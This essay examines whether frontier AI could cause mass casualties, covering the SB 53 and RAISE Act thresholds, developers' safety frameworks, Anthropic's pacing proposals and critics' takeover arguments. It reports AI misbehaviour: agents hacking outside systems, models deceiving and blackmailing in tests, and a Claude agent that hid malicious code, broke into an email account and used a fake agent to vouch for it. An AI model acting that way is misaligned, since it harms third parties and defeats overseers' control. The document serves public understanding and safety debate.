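# Could frontier AI cause mass casualties, and is building it reckless or responsible?

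## What is being claimed, and why it is disputed

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools it can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, calls a model general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks. A program that only plays chess would not qualify. Few companies train frontier systems, mainly because training takes so much computing power. These frontier developers include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

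Some of these companies state publicly that their systems could plausibly help to kill large numbers of people, and they continue to build them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that spreading the ability to create new biological threats as severe as the most dangerous known agents "could cause millions of deaths". Some people conclude that building carefully is the responsible course, because less careful companies would otherwise lead the field, while others conclude that building such systems at all is reckless. Other critics object to the warnings themselves. They argue that the warnings are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them, or that they serve the companies that issue them. Warnings of danger can make a product seem impressive, and they can also help bring about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them in their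 own favour.

These groups often have different dangers in mind, so it helps to fix how many deaths are in question.

### The thresholds in laws and company policies

Mass casualties are deaths or serious injuries from one event. Lawmakers and companies set the threshold at anywhere from dozens to thousands of people, and the low figures come from two American states.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storage, use or release of a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident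 in which the model does one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

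The legal term is wider than mass casualties because its billion-dollar clause can cover a cyberattack that ruins a bank and injures nobody. The number 50 is also a political choice. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, set the threshold at more than 100 people, and nothing known about AI supports one figure over the other. SB 53 requires a yearly official review of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", starting by 1 January 2027, but not of the casualty figure.

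New York now uses the same definition as California. The governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article in full. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the threshold at "more than fifty people", with the same billion-dollar alternative and the same list of model conduct. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compared the two statutes four days after the amendment was signed and found the same definition in both, so California's figure had not changed by then. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

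Both laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Neither law prohibits a company from building a model that carries such a risk.

OpenAI set its own bar much higher. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, uses a threshold of "greater than 50 fatalities". (The statute also counts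 serious injuries.) OpenAI acknowledges in the compliance document that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. The two thresholds are at least forty times apart, so if OpenAI reports that a model poses no risk of severe harm, that does not rule out an event that kills two hundred people.

OpenAI is revising the higher threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels that the document had anticipated. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that November, still uses the framework's existing risk categories and its two danger levels, High and Critical.

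### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Someone already wants to kill, and the system supplies what that person lacks, such as expert knowledge or help when an experiment fails. The dispute is over uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than with the best other help, usually the internet. A model that only repeats a library textbook provides no uplift. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with a basic technical background, in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering itself through connected equipment. Help for novices would make attacks more frequent, and help for experts could make the worst attack far worse. OpenAI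 measures the novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach High even if a rival's model already offers the same help. Misuse also includes cyberattacks, although these would usually cause deaths indirectly, for instance by damaging industrial or military systems.

Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Deaths could result without anyone intending them. OpenAI's compliance document describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The cause researchers discuss most is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. For example, training might reward something slightly different from what the developers wanted, and a capable system might then pursue it by means nobody approved. To kill people, a misaligned system would also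 need to work for long periods without direction, get past the people and programs that monitor it, and reach something lethal. Loss of control can overlap with misuse. A criminal who orders an AI agent to attack a hospital's network and then walks away has misused it, but California's clause on conduct without human oversight could also apply.

The claim that either route could end in human extinction is much stronger than the claim that it could cause mass casualties. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. An attack that killed 5,000 people would pass every threshold above but would not threaten humanity's survival. A test showing that a model helps novices grow a pathogen is direct evidence about the risk of mass casualties, but an argument for extinction needs further steps, such as a disease that reaches everyone or a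 system that defeats every attempt to stop it. Refuting an extinction scenario does not show that fifty or five thousand deaths are unlikely. A person's p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a smaller catastrophe, for which it gives at most a rough lower bound.

### Plausible, likely and certain

The companies usually claim that mass casualties are plausible. OpenAI's framework defines this to mean that it is "possible to identify a causal pathway" by which frontier AI leads to severe harm. That is a low bar, and it doesn't include a probability. Calling the harm likely would require an estimate of how often the pathway leads to it, and calling it certain would require showing that no safeguard, accident or change of plan could interrupt the pathway. California's phrase "foreseeable and material"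 suggests more than a bare possibility, but the legislature attached no number to it.

An unlikely event can still deserve a lot of attention if it would kill many people. A 1% chance of an event that kills 10,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, the same as an event certain to kill 100. Not everyone accepts that the two are equally bad, but the arithmetic explains why people can argue hard about a disaster that most of them expect never to happen.

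Company announcements often make an even weaker claim, that a capability cannot be ruled out. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. By 3 September, it had concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra did reach that level. Both statements concern what a model can do with the right tools and access. Deaths would also require an attacker or a malfunction, a failure of the safeguards, and a target whose collapse would kill people. The rating gives no probability for any of these.

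Nobody has a well-tested estimate of the whole chain from frontier AI to mass casualties. Alex Veiga of the Associated Press, in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), asked how reasonable it is to fear a cataclysm from AI and answered, "No one knows." Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

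### Danger, sincerity and justification

People arguing about frontier developers tend to conflate three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the people issuing the warnings believe them, and whether building the systems is justified. Answering one rarely settles another, although some combinations of answers are inconsistent.

Even if the danger is real and developers' warnings are sincere, building frontier AI could be justified or unjustified, depending on the benefits, how well the safeguards work and what other companies would do if one developer stopped. People who defend careful building and people who call it reckless can therefore agree about the danger and the sincerity of the warnings, and disagree only about whether building is justified. Recklessness ordinarily means knowingly taking a substantial risk to others without adequate justification. A developer that believes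 its own warnings knows about the risk, so its sincerity, though usually a point in its favour, also strengthens the accusation of recklessness.

If, to impress investors, an executive warns of a danger they don't believe in and it turns out to be real, the public faces the same risk as if the warning had been sincere, and only the blame changes. Someone who does not believe in a risk does not take it knowingly, so the better charges are dishonesty and perhaps negligence, if the evidence was there to see. Proof that a warning is profitable therefore does little to show that the danger is invented. It does not prove insincerity either, since people can believe claims they profit from making.

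Calling it reckless to build frontier AI because it could cause mass casualties assumes that there is a substantial risk of this happening. A critic who thinks that the companies invented the danger to sell software therefore cannot make that charge, but can still accuse them of deceiving customers and lawmakers, or object to other harms, such as lost jobs or lost privacy. If the warnings are sincere but mistaken, the accusation of deception is also wrong. The developer could still be faulted for going ahead while believing that it was endangering strangers. That may reflect badly on its character, but it is not evidence that the systems will kill anyone.

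Many people neither accept nor deny that frontier AI could cause mass casualties, because they think nobody can test the claim. Their uncertainty gives them no basis for calling the technology safe, and they can object to building it because nobody should impose a risk of unknown size on others. Someone equally unsure can oppose restrictions on a useful technology until there is better evidence. Both positions are consistent, but it is harder to defend a critic who dismisses the companies' warnings as empty and then cites the same warnings as proof that the companies are reckless.

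### From 2023 to December 2026

The dispute took its present form in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction. The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park, England, in November, and OpenAI published its original Preparedness Framework in December. In 2024 Seoul hosted a summit in May, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* connects with the state's later law, SB 53. The Paris summit took place in February 2025, OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April, California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York enacted the original RAISE Act in December. The second *International AI Safety Report*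 came out in February 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act in March, and OpenAI published its compliance framework in May. ABC7 reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had hacked into outside organisations during testing. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August and released the model on 3 September. Later that month two former Anthropic safety researchers publicly voiced their fears, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities deliberately, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card in November. In early December 2026 the RAISE Act was still a few weeks from taking effect.

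## The developers' case for building with caution

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that people who fear powerful AI should help to build it, and OpenAI's leaders reason along similar lines. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. It could do enormous good, and it could also do catastrophic harm.
3. People who take the harm seriously can do more to prevent it at the frontier than away from it.
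4. They should therefore build, with safeguards and a readiness to slow down.

Anthropic makes this case briefly in *Claude's Constitution*, the document it uses to shape the values of its Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith write there that Anthropic thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and develops it anyway. They call this "a calculated bet", not a contradiction. They reason that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. For background, they refer readers to the "core views" Anthropic published in 2023.

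Anthropic's bet could fail, and it assumes that powerful AI will be developed whether or not Anthropic takes part. Askell and Carlsmith also concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. So Anthropic defends its work as the best option in a bad situation. Anthropic agrees that the race between companies is dangerous, so showing this doesn't refute its defence. A critic has to show either that companies and governments could hold back powerful AI, or that Anthropic's participation makes the outcome worse.

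### Is it coming regardless?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the claim that powerful AI is inevitable in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay he published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple to keep from anyone, since it needs little more than data and raw computation. He adds that one company holding back would delay it very little, because competitors would soon build it. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian governments would continue, because the economic and military value is enormous and nobody could enforce a ban.

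The claim about one company is separate from the claim about governments, because one company's withdrawal could be futile even if an agreement among all of them would work. To justify joining the race, Anthropic needs only the claim that its own withdrawal would be futile, which is fairly easy to believe when several companies have models of similar ability. But Amodei also opposes a general halt, and that position depends on the claim about governments, which is a political forecast.

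His own proposals imply a weaker version of that forecast. He wants the United States to deny authoritarian states advanced chips and chip-making equipment. He thinks this could hold them back for a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes a future in which Chinese companies catch up with American ones because Washington failed to close loopholes in their access to computing power. If policy can change who leads and by how much, then "coming regardless" can mean only that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, possibly after a long delay.

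### The good, the harm and the frontier

Stopping AI development would mean forgoing its expected benefits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. On that view, delaying AI would also lead to deaths.

The harm comes from what Amodei calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January he thought it could be as little as one or two years away, but could also be considerably further off.

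Amodei argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which rarely go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 but did not use a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. He fears that AI would give a virologist's skill to people who have only the motive.

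He thinks loss of control is a real risk because models are unpredictable and some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and destructive. He attaches no probability to this risk, and he states that nothing in the essay is meant to convey even likelihood. He rejects the claim that a trained system could never do something dangerous unprompted. He thinks tests have already disproved it, because models from several companies have deceived, cheated and attempted blackmail in experiments. He also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, which he regards as a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof.

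In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) uses what he calls the "Race to the Top" to explain why someone who believes all this should build the technology instead of studying it from outside. He argues that a careful company publishes safety methods that rivals adopt, attracts good staff, which pushes rivals to match its practices, and gives the public detailed analyses of risk. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own firm, and a rival's interest in a practice does not show that the practice makes anyone safer, but the mechanism is believable.

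Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works better for the company in the lead, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The premise about the frontier therefore holds only if a careful developer removes more danger from its rivals' work than it adds through its own models and the extra speed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this is a poor trade-off. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice, and that even its best practice is "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's remark that the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

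### Why Amodei came to favour slowing down

In January Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and thought it could be slowed only slightly. But on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models.

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks that, if left unchecked, it could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

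The other was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked external computer systems without being asked to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about the same behaviour in more capable agents. He thinks that within six to twelve months, such agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged milder incidents at Anthropic.

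The two reasons depend on each other. Faster progress would be less alarming if developers could reliably control the results, as would badly behaved agents if they stayed weak for a decade. The inference also assumes that alignment, the work of making systems pursue what their developers intend, will improve more slowly than capability, but Amodei doesn't measure either rate.

He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one. He questioned what anyone would do with the extra time, because models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models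 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

That is a good reply to the proposal that researchers should have stopped in 2023 to do alignment experiments, but a weaker one to the argument that governments needed the time. Amodei himself lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and legislators did not need a dangerous model to start deliberating. Three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had complained that AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses in the years that Congress can take to act. He also explained that he had not pressed for binding rules sooner because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early rules might have missed the most important ones. But if slowing down is useful only once models are capable enough to be worth studying, the right moment to slow down will always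 come close to the danger.

### The three steps

Amodei's plan for pacing has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order.

Under the step Amodei calls embedded evaluators, each frontier developer gives an outside team employee-level access. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a possible evaluator. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) describes the arrangement as a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the building. It is meant to fix a weakness in self-reporting. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include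 and omit".

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can discover and report a broken promise, but the proposal gives that evaluator no power to halt a training run.

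In the next step, democratic coordination, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that parts of this are legally difficult and need government help. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact to improve products more slowly could look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the public would clearly benefit.

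Global coordination would bring in authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". The main difficulty is verification, since each side would need to know that the other had slowed down. In his November essay, Amodei names China as the partner and combines cooperation on safety with continued controls on chip exports to China. Chinese officials may not see the two policies as compatible.

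In September, Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to only one of the three steps, admitting embedded evaluators, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The other two steps were requests. Admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development, so at that point Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down without promising to do so alone. That fits the premise that rivals would take the place of any company that slowed down, and Amodei said a coordinated slowdown would let companies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead.

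On 30 November Anthropic went further, delaying training of its latest model by at least six weeks. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards, not to any specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself.

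Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median figures from the group's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day waiting period, required by law | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
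| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The training delay gains so little because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland says the uncertainty is wide and his figure for the delay is probably a little low. He also favours a full pause, so he has no stake in making these measures look adequate. Still, his estimate of two or three days would have to be very wrong for the delay to gain the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

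### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's chief scientist published a related argument six days before Amodei's September essay. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had first planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence what advanced AI would do to the world. Amodei shares that premise, but his main reasons for continuing are the example a careful company sets and the danger of authoritarian states building advanced AI first. Pachocki never mentions authoritarian rivals. He says the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is defence, because people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new protections.

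Defence is a real benefit, but the argument has no stopping point. Each more capable system creates a need for a more capable defender, which is itself a new frontier system that could go wrong. Pachocki seems aware of this, since he warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

He and Amodei also differ on self-improvement. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous and ill-advised for any company to let AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher part of its most urgent goal, although Pachocki wants people to stay involved. In the companion post that Fortune (2026) described, OpenAI said people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Pachocki says OpenAI steers its research this way because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't think greatly accelerating the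 research is the right collective choice. His account describes a dilemma in which each developer has reason to do what it thinks the field as a whole should not.

Their proposals for government differ too. In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for a regulator with power to block or reverse a release. OpenAI's federal framework, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Developers can therefore use the premise that others will build anyway to justify loosening precautions as well as taking them.

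According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that AI as capable as people could bring great benefits and severe harm. It treats the subject mainly as a research problem and sets out technical work against misuse and misalignment. Anthropic devotes much more of its writing to whether a responsible person should be building the technology at all.

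### Neither safe nor an act of hubris

Amodei describes Anthropic's course as "a middle way". He says refusing to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building too fast is reckless. In the November essay, he argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

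Care makes any technology less dangerous, as a carefully built aircraft is safer than a carelessly built one. But the middle way relies on many assumptions, including that care would make the risk from AI "very small" and not just "smaller". That assumption needs support, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

For a slowdown to work, researchers must be able to solve the alignment problem in the time it adds. Amodei speaks of a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no purely domestic slowdown could be enough. This may be the most important factual disagreement between the developers and people who want a pause. If Lifland is right, a company could follow every step of Amodei's domestic plan and still build something it can't control.

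Developers also need to be able to tell whether their methods have worked, and their own evidence on this is discouraging. Amodei reported in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally to make it believe it was unobserved, it behaved worse. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Pachocki reports that the company is becoming less able to depend on this. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

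Careful companies cannot make the total risk small if careless ones build similar systems. Amodei agrees that the worst companies can endanger everyone even when the best have excellent practices, and he sees legislation as the only solution. Building with caution therefore depends partly on lawmakers. The developer must also be willing to lose money when caution requires it. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. Karpf replies that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's public share sale, which raised $81 billion on 19 November.

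Amodei says repeatedly that developers might fail to control what they build, which answers the simplest charge of hubris, that they are certain they can. His position still requires great confidence that a company racing its rivals will notice in time that it is failing.

### What would make the developers stop

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He promises in a brief parenthetical that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but he names no test result or event that would trigger this.

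It also fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Suppose Anthropic found strong evidence that powerful AI was far more dangerous than it had thought. If others would build it anyway, having cautious people at the frontier would matter even more, so by the reasoning behind the bet, Anthropic should stay. Stopping would make sense only if it changed what others did, for instance by persuading governments that the danger was real. Anthropic's 2023 core views allowed for this to some extent, describing a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe and the company's job is to prove that and raise the alarm. Lifland similarly argues for pausing now, partly because a pause would show China that the United States was serious.

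The developers adjust their caution in response to evidence. In January Amodei treated a substantial slowdown as untenable, but by September he was demanding one, and he named the observations that had changed his mind. In June he wrote that stricter rules might be due if AI systems came to threaten humanity and not only public safety, which would make them more like nuclear material than aircraft. In November he asked for laws that would block the training or release of any model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Pachocki says that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling "as needed".

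All these conditions concern how fast to go or whether a particular model should proceed, and evidence about them can delay a model by six weeks or keep it off the market. The decision to be a frontier developer depends on the belief that others will build if Anthropic does not, and no safety test of Claude could disprove that. Only competitors and governments could disprove it, by agreeing to slow down and keeping the agreement.

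## The case that building these systems is reckless

People who call frontier AI development reckless rely on at least four arguments, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody using present methods can build superintelligence safely. Other critics ask how developers can carry on if they believe their own estimates of the chance of disaster. Others object on moral grounds that it is wrong to build something that could kill other people merely because someone else would build it. Finally, some critics object that the companies, whatever they believe, are racing each other.

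### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. They think safety methods will have to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everybody. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends this claim at length. The argument has roughly five steps:

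1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and people could not stop it.
2. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to do this.
3. Success with weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones, partly because a system that knows it would lose a fight with humanity has reason to behave well whatever its goals.
4. Developers understand too little of what happens inside their models to work out in advance which safety methods will fail.
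5. Poorly understood engineering seldom works the first time, and after this failure nobody would be left to try again.

Yudkowsky points out that you can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. He also cites two spacecraft failures. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity. The engineers knew the physics and had tested the probe, but no test on Earth reproduced those months in space. The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another one. Similarly, a fault that makes an AI misbehave after release might also disable the means of correcting it.

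Yudkowsky objects to attempting superintelligence now, with methods he compares to medieval alchemy, but he does not think safe superintelligence is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an earlier list of his reasons for pessimism, he wrote that none of the difficulties was beyond human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

The usual reply is that AI improves gradually, so developers can find and correct mistakes as they go. A reader collected several versions of this argument beneath Yudkowsky's essay. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, wrote in 2022 that researchers would learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Samuel Marks, who now leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve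 their methods.

Joe Carlsmith, who co-wrote Claude's Constitution, published *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) before he joined Anthropic. He ties the critical try to the point when AI systems first become able to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Until then, he argues, people can learn from failures that don't end the world, for instance by catching an AI in an attempted takeover. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing succeeded because engineers had practised in safer settings similar enough to the real one.

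Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems but doubts they will learn enough. France applied the lessons of the First World War when it built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, and Germany went through the Ardennes forest instead. The invasion was gradual in that one unit crossed the border after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between them. Developers could likewise notice every warning sign and still be unable to act on it before the next, stronger system arrived.

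Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that Germany had only one chance too, and won. They are right that having a single chance doesn't make failure likely. An AI system attempting a takeover might also have to succeed the first time. Others suggest running many superintelligent systems that keep one another in check. Yudkowsky replies that the systems could make a deal among themselves that left humans out, and that these checks would also have to work on the first attempt.

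The dispute therefore depends on how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Mars Observer and the moon landing were both NASA projects and had opposite results, so they don't settle this. But the engineers on both had a tested theory of how their machines worked, and nobody has a comparable theory of a large AI model, which favours Yudkowsky's side. In favour of the other side, models' misbehaviour in 2026 gave developers the early warnings Marks had hoped for, while the systems were still weak enough for people to stop.

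Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, writes that the best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem for us. Those systems might be faulty or even working against their developers, and people would find it increasingly hard to check their work. He thinks the plan is better than its critics allow but "nowhere near good enough". He and other insiders therefore have a fair answer to the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but not to the weaker claim that the danger is substantial, which is enough to support the charge of recklessness.

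### Christiano's warning

Christiano has become much more worried than his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky might suggest. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). At the time, he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and previously led alignment work at OpenAI and safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

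Paul Christiano defines a takeover as a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying it is reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. He thinks a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will intervene and lower the odds, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview released on 16 November, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

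His reason is that companies train their models in a way that rewards a good score, whether or not the model was trying to help. In the method he helped to invent, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers with high ratings. As models become more capable, they learn to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field recounts it, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent concealed what it had done, broke into a maintainer's email account and set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code.

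This is good evidence that a capable agent will sometimes deceive people who could keep it from getting a high score. It is weaker evidence of a coming takeover, which would require a system to plan against humanity as a whole and win. Christiano's case for takeover risk also relies on a forecast of how quickly AI will advance. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

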